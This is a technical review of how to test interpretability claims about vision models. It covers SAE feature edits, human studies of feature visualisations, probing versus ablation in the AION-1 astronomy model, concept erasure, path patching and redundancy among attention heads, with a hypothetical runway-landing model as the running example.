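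It is often hard to change one output without changing others. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success with DINOv2 as the image encoder, where removing a "chocolate" direction from only the patches that showed a cookie changed a model's description from a chocolate cookie to a sandwich. With CLIP, edits to selected patches often did nothing, and an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog by editing every token instead produced a description of a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

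The expected output may also fail to change even when the label is correct. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) suppressed a "tower" feature that was active on both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but hardly at all on churches, probably because the network can also recognise churches by their steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label.

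Flovik also varied the strength of the edit. As suppression of a "church" feature increased, accuracy on churches stayed level and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on other classes remained high. Accuracy can drop sharply even if the edit's effect on the scores grows steadily. If "church" scores 8, the next class scores 5, and each step of the edit lowers the church score by 1, the answer does not change until the church score has fallen by more than 3. Recording the scores is therefore better than counting correct answers.

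However, Flovik's edit is less specific than subtracting an atom. It shrinks the classifier's weights on every coordinate that the atom's direction uses, whether or not the atom is active on the image. Other features that use the same coordinates lose influence too, so the church atom may not account for the whole curve.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) combines strength and selectivity in one measure. The experimenter removes between 1% and 99% of the channels most closely associated with a class, then plots the remaining performance on that class and on another randomly chosen class. The difference between the areas under the two curves shows how selective the damage is.

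Most features are inactive on most images, so removing a random set as a control may have no effect. To avoid this, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, compared each set of selected features with 20 control sets of the same size and similar frequency and strength of activation. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design.

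Another useful control is a dictionary with no learned directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a sparse autoencoder for a language model scored 0.72 on a test of causal editing after normal training, and 0.56 when its atoms kept their random starting directions. So a successful edit does not by itself show that training found the model's own features.

A random control can change how strong an ablation result looks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* selects the features in each layer that contribute most to a class, then tests them by replacing their values with medians. In DINOv2, this removed 99.8% of the class score, averaged over different numbers of features, but removing random features also took away 90.1%. Keeping only the selected features distinguished them from random ones much better, preserving 85.1% of the score compared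 with 27.5%.

The same study also gives a convincing example of a selective edit. A vision transformer had learned to associate graffiti with freight cars, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. The researchers looked for misleading features like this in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed one feature for each. The model became better at distinguishing images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading feature, and the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

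## Do pictures of a feature predict its behaviour?

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" atom, the model's answer changed as the label implied. Pictures can face a comparable test. If they convey what a feature responds to, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures the value of an explanation in this way:

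utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term is easy to forget. It is needed because people can sometimes guess the right answer without seeing any pictures of the feature, and those correct guesses don't show that the pictures help.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran an early test of this kind on filters inside InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a filter very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the filter more.

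In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the utility was about 42 points for photographs and 32 for synthetic images. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and experts did no better than beginners. Many publications show just one picture per feature, and with a single reference image instead of 18, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

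Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work best. To the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs, Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a network behaves on natural images. That justifies the choice of test images, but it doesn't show what the participants had learned. For example, neuron 3b:379 detects curves, but the images that activate it most strongly often show clocks. Someone who mistakes it for a clock detector will pick the photograph with the clock and be right.

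### Covering part of a photograph

A harder test is to identify what in a photograph causes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They placed a plain square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it reduced the activation least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Believing that the unit detects clocks helps less here, because the answer depends on which part of the clock the square hides.

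The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed five groups of 50, each with a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images therefore helped by eight points, and the alternatives by six or seven. The differences between the kinds of picture were not statistically significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants, so lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the result.

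The 60% accuracy without pictures is as informative as the 68% with them. Always keeping the main object visible gets 63% right, and so does always hiding the less varied region, though neither rule uses any information about the unit. Someone who labels a feature from pictures could easily be relying on the same assumptions, particularly that a network must be responding to the object a person would notice first.

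The test may understate what people learned. The square has a fixed size and shape, so it can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and some pairs of images differed little in activation. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation, and it varied a lot between units. A unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, while others were near chance whatever the participants saw. These problems affect all the groups, so they are not a reason to believe that synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

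In the same kind of test, Fel and colleagues found that MACO's pictures had an advantage over older synthetic images. They gave each participant 57 trials and included a control group that saw no pictures. The trials were about ImageNet classes, though, and people already know roughly what belongs to a class, so the benefit could be smaller for an unnamed atom in a middle layer.

### Larger models and weaker responses

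Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine models by asking participants to choose between two photographs. They tested 84 randomly drawn units from each model with more than 1,900 participants in total. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, did at least as well as a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network. Neither a bigger model nor hundreds of millions of extra training images made single units easier to understand.

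The 80% accuracy depends on easy test images, the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so participants understood only a very small part of the unit's behaviour.

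This version may be unfair if a unit responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations declined smoothly, with no separate peak of strong ones, and concluded that the test images probably elicit the same kind of behaviour as the reference images. A smooth decline doesn't guarantee this, though, as the gradual shift from curves to straight lines in 3b:379 shows. If the meaning does change, top-activating examples are still misleading about the weaker responses.

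Experiments with people are too expensive for whole networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. For each test photograph q it calculates

margin(q) = s(q, strong references) − s(q, weak references)

where s is the average visual similarity between q and a set of reference images. The photograph with the larger margin is the program's choice, and a unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right answer. The scores correlated with people's accuracy on individual units at 0.80, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. When 236 new participants took the test, their accuracy came close to the predictions.

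This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Most of the differences between models came from how many nearly uninterpretable units each had. In a first comparison, units from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original layers, even though the blind raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons.

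A feature can score highly without being meaningful. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its score jumped during the first pass through the data, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that more complex detectors replace simple ones for colours and shapes. If so, this kind of score would be higher for atoms that detect a satellite palette than for atoms that detect the geometry of a runway, regardless of which the landing model needs more.

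### Clicking and describing

Another flaw in the choice between two photographs is that participants can compare them with the weakly activating references and eliminate the one that looks similar. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a control that replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which give very little information about the feature. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they reached 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

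The control also changes the ranking of the two models. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet is 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own. The automated score subtracts similarity to the weak references, so it may misrank models for the same reason.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that did not involve choosing from a pair, and applied them to SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO picture and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with a heatmap for each. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

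| Model | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The DINOv2 result matters most for the landing model, which started from a smaller version of DINOv2. People were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, yet their clicks were the least accurate and their descriptions agreed the least. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood a picture.

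Models whose features were concentrated in small regions got higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91). With only six models, this could reflect some other difference between them, but it makes sense that people find a compact region easier to point at. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict either kind of score.

The click score gives 50 points to a click on a spot with average heat and scales the rest by rank. Suppose a feature's heat is so concentrated that 80% of the image lies below the average. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 75 and one at the 40th scores 25, but random clicks average only 35. The intended chance level of 50 is therefore too high for concentrated features. People who had seen no pictures of the feature would probably click on the main object rather than at random. Many of the features are likely to respond to that object, because the researchers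 selected features that were important for classifying the image. Without such a group as a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a score of 71 or 86 is due to the pictures.

### What a maximum leaves open

Synthetic images did worse than photographs in the first experiment and no better in the second. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, offer a possible reason, which is that networks process them differently. They worked with the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, they measured how similar its activity was for three pairs of images:

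- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats;
- photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane;
- a photograph of a class and the synthetic image for that class.

The similarity scores were rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an image synthesised for "cat" as to a photograph of an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third.

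Some difference between synthetic images and photographs is arguably desirable, because a synthetic image is meant to leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause, such as the blue sky around an aeroplane's wings. But the score stayed near 0 even in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. If a synthetic image shows a cat's paws, units that detect paws in photographs should respond to it. The test covers only one method on one network. Accentuated images, which start from a photograph, produced internal activity much closer to that produced by real images, so this problem doesn't affect all synthetic images equally.

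The second part of the argument is mathematical and applies to every method that shows only extremes. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a function f its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. If they guess the midpoint of those values for a new image, they will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other guess based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, even knowing that f is a neural network or that it always increases with its inputs. For any such function, there is another with the same extremes for which the guess fails.

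A function of two inputs shows why. Let e be the sharpness of a runway edge and y the strength of a yellow cast, both between 0 and 1, and let the feature's activity be

f = a·e + (1 − a)·y

with a between 0 and 1. The strongest response comes from a sharp edge with a strong yellow cast, and the weakest from an image with neither, whatever the value of a. A feature with a = 0.99 is almost purely a content feature and one with a = 0.01 almost purely a style feature, but their extreme pictures are identical. An image with a sharp edge and no cast would distinguish them immediately, because it gives 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

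The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that pictures are useless for the networks people train in practice. Participants in the first experiment did much better with synthetic images than without them. But an aviation authority needs something closer to a guarantee, and it may not have trained the network. Developers can also build networks that produce misleading visualisations but behave practically the same on ordinary images.

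Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they recommend always combining them with other methods. Their opponents largely agree. *Feature Visualization* had already acknowledged that the method would never be enough by itself, and the curve-detector study used other methods to test what its pictures suggested. The disagreement is more about common practice, in which researchers often present a picture and a label without any further test.

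### The "Elsewhere" atoms of DINOv2

Heatmaps on real photographs can also mislead. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" atoms in DINOv2, and for several ImageNet classes, one of these atoms was among the three most important. In a photograph of a rabbit, such an atom is active on many patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit. Anyone looking at the heatmap would label the atom "background" or "grass", and might conclude that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image.

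That label implies that the atom should stay active if the rabbit disappears and the grass remains. Fel and colleagues tested this by masking parts of the image and recording the atom's activation. Masking the rabbit switched the atom off. The heatmap correctly showed where the atom was active, but the rabbit caused the activation, and attention had carried the information to the surrounding patches.

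Fel and colleagues interpret each atom as a kind of logical statement that the object exists, but not here. The evidence that the atoms depend on the object is stronger than the evidence for this reading. The rabbit atom could also be a general signal that the image contains a rabbit, which the model stores mainly in patches that contain little other information. Moving the rabbit, or replacing it with a fox of the same size and shape, would help to distinguish these explanations. The examples, which include rabbits, foxes and cats, don't establish what share of the 32,000 atoms behaves this way.

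The same mistake could lead a reviewer to label a content atom in the landing model as style. Suppose an atom is active on the fields on both sides of a runway, but painting over the runway switches it off. The atom then carries information about the runway and should be classed as content. A reviewer looking at its pictures would probably call it a texture of the surroundings, which is how Valentin and colleagues describe some of their style atoms.

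The case also matters for the clicking task, because Colin and colleagues scored clicks against heatmaps from the same masking method. For an "Elsewhere" atom, the heatmap highlights the rabbit, so a participant who clicked there would score highly even though the atom is inactive there. "Where is this feature?" has two correct answers for such an atom, so a display should include both the heatmap and a map of where the atom is active.

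### Which examples to show

Accurate pictures can still mislead if they are a poor sample of what activates the feature. In the landing model, an average atom is active on up to 190,000 patches, since each of the 12.2 million patches uses at most eight of the 512 atoms. Valentin and colleagues showed four patches per atom. The simplest remedy is to look further down the ranking, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detectors.

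Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to draw images from the whole range in a controlled way. Any cut-off is arbitrary, and they show that for rare features many of the selected images can lie just above it, so a small change in the cut-off may replace much of the selection. They instead give every image a weight that grows with the feature's activity:

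q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

Here p(x) is how common image x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activity, and β controls how strongly the selection favours high activity. Suppose that among 1,000 images, 900 have activity 0, 90 have activity 2 and 10 have activity 5. Showing only the top ten would leave out every image with activity 2. With β = 1, images with activity 5 make up 49% of the sample, those with activity 2 make up 22% and those with activity 0 make up 30%, so a viewer also sees images that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

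Zhou and colleagues generate new images with a diffusion model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and steer it towards images that activate the feature more strongly. They tested the method on 100 randomly chosen, strongly active features in a convolutional version of DINOv3. Four people and two language models rated sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave the new method 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers image generation with text prompts.

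Random selection and blind rating make this more convincing than a few attractive figures. But the blind comparison left out ordinary photographs, the baseline that had outperformed synthetic images in 2020. The raters also judged whether a set of images had a clear common theme, not whether the theme predicted the feature's behaviour. Realistic images are likely to seem clearer regardless of how well they predict it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

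The choice of features to show can mislead readers as much as the choice of images. Borowski and colleagues compared filters picked for their clear pictures with randomly picked ones and found only a small, non-significant difference in accuracy, but their experiment was small and used one network. In InceptionV1, the automated scores averaged 0.99 for the 42 easiest of the untested units and 0.63 for the 42 hardest, so a figure drawn only from the easiest units would make the network look almost completely understood.

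A reviewer can use a random sample to estimate what share of labels fail a test. If they draw 50 atoms at random and all 50 labels pass, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of all the labels would fail. Automated measures can help people decide which features to inspect more closely. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a feature's examples share a theme, and another of whether the examples contain several unrelated themes.

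Hiding the expected label prevents the researcher's expectations from influencing raters, but the DINOv2 result shows that raters can be confidently wrong even without that hint, so they should have to predict the feature's behaviour. For the landing model, each rater could study the pictures of a randomly drawn atom and then compare two versions of a new runway crop, one with the threshold markings painted over and one with the yellow cast removed. The rater would predict which version activates the atom more. A second group could provide a baseline by answering the same questions after studying the pictures of a different atom.

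## Do readable features get used, and are removable ones unused?

Even if a rater can predict an atom's behaviour perfectly, the model may not depend on that atom. A linear probe and an ablation can also identify different components, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study of the astronomy model AION-1.

### Estimating a galaxy's redshift

Astronomers can measure a galaxy's redshift precisely by splitting its light into a spectrum, but that takes a lot of telescope time. A faster method is to estimate the redshift from the galaxy's brightness through a few coloured filters. Dust makes this harder because it dims a galaxy and makes it look redder, as redshift does.

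Zhang and colleagues gave AION-1 nine numbers for each galaxy: its brightness in eight bands of visible and infrared light, and the amount of dust in our own galaxy along the line of sight. They ran the model on these numbers with and without an image of the galaxy, and trained a separate readout to predict redshift in each case. They scored the predictions for 13,551 held-out galaxies by R², the share of the variation in redshift they account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was 0.869 with the numbers alone and 0.931 with the image added.

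The galaxies that benefited tended to be dusty or spread out. Most of the improvement came from the model's first layer, so the researchers examined that layer's twelve attention heads.

### The head a probe would pick

Spatial extent was an obvious candidate for what the image adds. Zhang and colleagues measured it as the share of a galaxy's light that falls outside a small central circle, and trained a linear probe to predict this share from each head's output. The probe did best on head 1, with an R² of 0.767 against 0.643 for the next head. Other evidence also linked head 1 to spatial extent. It attends mostly to the bright patches of a galaxy, and a single direction accounts for 84% of the variation in its output across patches. Activity along that direction tracks a patch's distance from the centre of the image.

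Yet setting Head 1's output to zero changed the redshift R² by less than 0.002, even for the most extended galaxies. The head would not normally output zero, so the researchers also replaced its output for each of 1,583 extended galaxies with its output for a compact galaxy at almost the same redshift. The predictions moved less than 1% of the way towards those for the compact galaxies.

It would be easy to conclude that the model ignores extent, but edited images show otherwise. The researchers replaced each galaxy with a compact blob, or blurred it so that it looked more extended, and kept its brightness in each band the same. R² fell to 0.556 with the blobs and 0.766 with the blur. A drop alone could mean only that the model handles strange images badly. The pattern across galaxies is more informative:

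| Galaxies | Original image | Compact blob | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most compact fifth | 0.906 | 0.671 | 0.540 |
| Most extended fifth | 0.934 | 0.309 | 0.793 |

Each edit did the most harm to the galaxies whose extent it misrepresented most. The blob results alone would be ambiguous, because a blob also removes details such as spiral arms, which large galaxies have more of. But the blur did the most harm to compact galaxies, which have little detail to lose.

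The model can use extent and still work without Head 1 because the other heads also carry the information. A probe on the other eleven heads reached 0.771, about the same as a probe on Head 1 alone. A probe on all twelve reached 0.891, so Head 1 contains some detail about extent that a probe can't get from the others, but the redshift readout evidently doesn't depend on it.

### Erasing a direction instead of a head

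If several heads carry a property, an experimenter can try to remove it from the running sum they all write to. This is called linear concept erasure. Zhang and colleagues used the method introduced in *LEACE* (2023), which makes a property unreadable to linear probes while changing the activity as little as possible. For a property measured by a single number, the formula is

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

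Here x is the activity, μ is its average, Σ describes how the neurons vary together, and σ lists each neuron's covariance with the property. Suppose two neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, and their covariances with extent are 0.4 and 0.2. For a galaxy that is 2 above average on the first neuron and average on the second, the fraction is (0.4 × 2) / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 4. The formula subtracts 4 × (0.4, 0.2) = (1.6, 0.8), which leaves the galaxy at 0.4 and −0.8 relative to the average. After the formula is applied to every galaxy, neither neuron covaries with extent across the set.

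No linear probe can then achieve a lower squared error than always guessing the average. This protection is called linear guardedness. It is limited because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, two groups with the same average can still differ in how they rank. Suppose a direction has strength 0 on every simulator image, −1 on 90% of satellite images and 9 on the rest. Both groups average 0, but a random simulator image scores higher than a random satellite image 90% of the time.

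In AION-1, erasing extent from the first layer's output reduced the probe's R² from 0.903 to zero. After the next layer's attention step, R² was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unmodified model.

This is possible because the guarantee covers only linear readings of the average over all tokens. Suppose a compact galaxy has activity 4 on one patch and 0 on another, while an extended galaxy has 2 on both. Both averages are 2, but an attention head that gives more weight to the most active patch can tell the two galaxies apart. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether AION-1 rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one.

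The erasure did have an effect that lasted to the end of the model, where a probe for redshift scored 0.865, down from 0.918. Erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels instead gave 0.908. The researchers take this as further evidence that the model uses extent. It is weaker evidence than the edited images, because distant galaxies tend to look smaller, so erasing extent probably removes some information about redshift directly.

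### The head the model needs

Zhang and colleagues then ranked the heads by the effect of removing them. Zeroing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.003. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, R² fell by 0.108 without Head 3, which made the predictions slightly worse than those made without an image. They also replaced the other eleven heads with their averages, so that only Head 3 responded to the individual galaxy. R² was then 0.928, almost the same as the full model's 0.931.

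Probes recovered only limited information about dust from Head 3's output, although the evidence so far would lead many people to label the head "dust". A linear probe reached 0.264, the highest of the twelve heads but far below the 0.589 available at the end of the model, and a small nonlinear network reached only 0.397. The readout doesn't seem to rely on even this information, since erasing it from Head 3's output did no more harm than erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels. Head 3 may instead supply information that is useful for any galaxy but especially hard to get from the nine numbers when there is a lot of dust.

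The researchers tested several ideas about what that might be:

| Head 3 might… | If so… | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct for dust in our own galaxy | its output for the green-filter brightness should vary with that dust | correlation of −0.03 |
| follow a step in the spectrum that moves between filters as redshift grows | its attention should shift from the green filter to the red one | no such shift |
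| map colour or brightness across the galaxy | the patches covering the galaxy should supply most of its effect | the brightest quarter supplied 2% |
| resolve conflicts between the image and the nine numbers | removing it should matter most when they disagree | it mattered less than half as much |

All these tests depend on someone having thought of the right calculation. In a test that did not, the researchers added Head 3's output to a probe on the model's activity without images and measured how much of the missing redshift information it supplied. It closed 5% of the gap, or 10% when they kept the patches separate instead of averaging them. The information may become readable only after later layers have processed it.

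### Following one head's output

To look for those later steps, Zhang and colleagues used path patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, describes the procedure in detail. Ordinary ablation removes a head's output for everything that follows, whereas path patching removes it for one receiver at a time. In AION-1 it worked like this:

1. Run the model normally and keep a copy of its activity.
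2. Choose a later head and recompute its output as if Head 3 had contributed nothing.
3. Leave Head 3's contribution in place for all the other heads.
4. Compare the new prediction with the original.

If the prediction gets much worse, Head 3 works largely through the chosen head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) recommends the technique for stating such claims exactly and testing them.

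The researchers first estimated the importance of all the model's 144 heads, then tested the connections from Head 3 to the most promising later ones. Cutting a connection greatly changed the receiving head's output, but no cut reproduced more than 7% of Head 3's effect on the prediction. They also zeroed Head 3 while holding four of these later heads at their normal outputs, so that the damage couldn't spread through them. This prevented only 3% of the loss for the dustiest galaxies. Head 3's influence may travel through the MLPs, through many weak connections at once, or straight to the readout. The researchers can't tell which, because they searched only attention heads.

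### Why removing one head may change nothing

Suppose two attention heads in the last layer of the landing model detect the same runway corner. Each adds 10 to the logit of the correct patch, the other 255 patches have logits of 0, and the corner lies 70 pixels from the centre of the image.

| Heads present | Weight on the correct patch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 0 px |
| Either one | 0.99 | 0.8 px |
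| Neither | 0.004 | 70 px |

Removing the two heads one at a time makes each look unimportant, but removing both gives all patches equal weight and puts the prediction in the middle of the image.

The same thing can happen inside a single attention head. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Blocking either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both are blocked.

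In the two-head example, the remaining head does exactly what it did before, which is redundancy. In compensation, a later component changes what it does after the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual statements to complete and measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of the word the model chose. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on another statement and measured again.

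After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes raised the chosen word's score more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer normally contributes 10 points, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

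*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate when individual attention heads are removed, though incompletely. This compensation seems to depend on which heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads by first removing the three heads they back up, and identified them well, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an AUROC of only 0.40, no better than chance.

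It is less clear that "repair" is the right word. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the opposing heads already act as counterweights in the intact model, so ablation only removes what they were opposing. Under either account, ablation understates the removed component's contribution.

### Removing many heads at once

As with the units of a convolutional network, removing attention heads in groups can reveal what single ablations miss. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph. In one widely used model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases. The researchers therefore removed many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

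score ≈ b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …

Each x is 1 if a head is present and 0 if it is not, and θ estimates how much the head contributes.

In the landing example, the weight on the correct patch is about 1 when at least one head is present and about 0 when both are missing. Fitting the formula to the four possible combinations gives each head a θ of 0.5, although removing either alone has almost no effect. The formula is only an approximation, because adding separate effects can't capture the fact that either head alone is enough. It predicts 0.25 with both heads missing and 1.25 with both present. For the ten models that Kim and colleagues studied, the formula explained more than 77% of the variation on average.

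They also found that a few of the highest-ranked heads were enough to restore 80% of the score, but many more had to be removed before it fell below 20%. The landing example has the same asymmetry, since one head is enough to find the corner, but two must be removed to prevent that.

The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) looked at answers that changed when a group of heads was removed. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of these answers stayed the same whichever single head was removed, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B. Both models, like those of Kim and colleagues, contain a language model, so the results are weak evidence about vision models on their own.

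### Redundancy and compensation in vision models

The best evidence from image classifiers comes from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026). MambaVision combines attention with Mamba, another method of passing information between patches. In the smallest version, removing each of the six attention blocks separately caused accuracy drops that add up to 3.0 percentage points. Removing all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times as much. In the largest version, the ratio was 8.4.

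But a joint loss larger than the sum of the single losses doesn't prove redundancy. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and two blocks contribute 2 points each, one from a dog's ears and the other from its fur. The answer stays correct if either block is removed but not if both are, even though neither duplicates the other. Kousar and Zia partly controlled for this by disturbing all the blocks equally strongly but with scrambled content. The joint loss was then at most 2.5 times the sum of the single losses, so the content of the blocks matters. For most of the pairs they tested this way, however, scrambled disturbances accounted for nearly all of the extra damage.

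Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied four video transformers with 384 attention heads each. They removed a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times and scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. In one of the models, removing heads that attend mainly to nearby patches and moments did more damage than removing an equal number of the top-scoring heads, so even scores from joint removals can miss what a group does together. Because the researchers trained a new classifier after every removal, their results show what information was still readable, which may differ from what a fixed task head would use.

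Researchers can also be too quick to infer redundancy. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for heads that respond to misleading marks on chest X-rays. Zeroing the most strongly suspected head changed 5% of the model's predictions, and zeroing all three suspected heads changed 10%. But predictions changed no more often for X-rays with the marks (9.8%) than for normal ones (11.7%). The paper concludes that other components must also encode the marks. That may be true, but the result would look the same if the three heads were unrelated to the marks, or if the marks didn't affect the model's predictions. Finding a larger group of components whose removal affects only predictions for the marked X-rays would be much better evidence.

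None of these experiments shows compensation in the strict sense, because none measures whether later components respond to the removal. Gandelsman and colleagues suspected compensation in CLIP, and *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) offers it as an explanation for attention heads that produce clear pictures but have little effect when removed. So redundancy has reasonable support in vision models, but compensation is still a plausible guess carried over from language models. The landing model would be a good place to test it, by recording how much each later layer adds to a corner's logits, removing an earlier head, and checking whether those amounts change.

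### What each result supports

A strong probe shows that information is present at one point in the model, but Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that this may have little to do with whether the model uses it. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then copied tokens between images with different counts. In the middle layers, copying one shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly from such tokens. In the last layers, probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens had no effect. A likely reason is that a standard classification head reads only the class token, so information that reaches a patch token late has little chance to affect the answer. The landing model's head reads the patch tokens directly, so the same information could affect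 its output.

If removing a component has no effect, the model doesn't need it on the images tested, as long as everything else is in place. This is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use a property when few other components could compensate. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models with two layers and one attention head per layer. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions they relied on made almost no difference. In a larger model, the sensible next step is to change the property in the image, as Zhang and colleagues did with extent. If the output changes, the model uses the property, and the search can move on to groups of components. In the landing model, later layers can't compensate for a removed atom because only the task head comes after the atoms, but two atoms could still be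 redundant with each other.

A large effect from removing a component shows that the model depends on it, provided the disturbance itself didn't cause the damage. It doesn't show that the component's label is correct, as Head 3 demonstrates. If removing a "runway edge" atom moves the predicted corners, a further test would be to paint over the edge in the image. If the label is right, the atom should weaken, and restoring its original strength should move the corners at least part of the way back.

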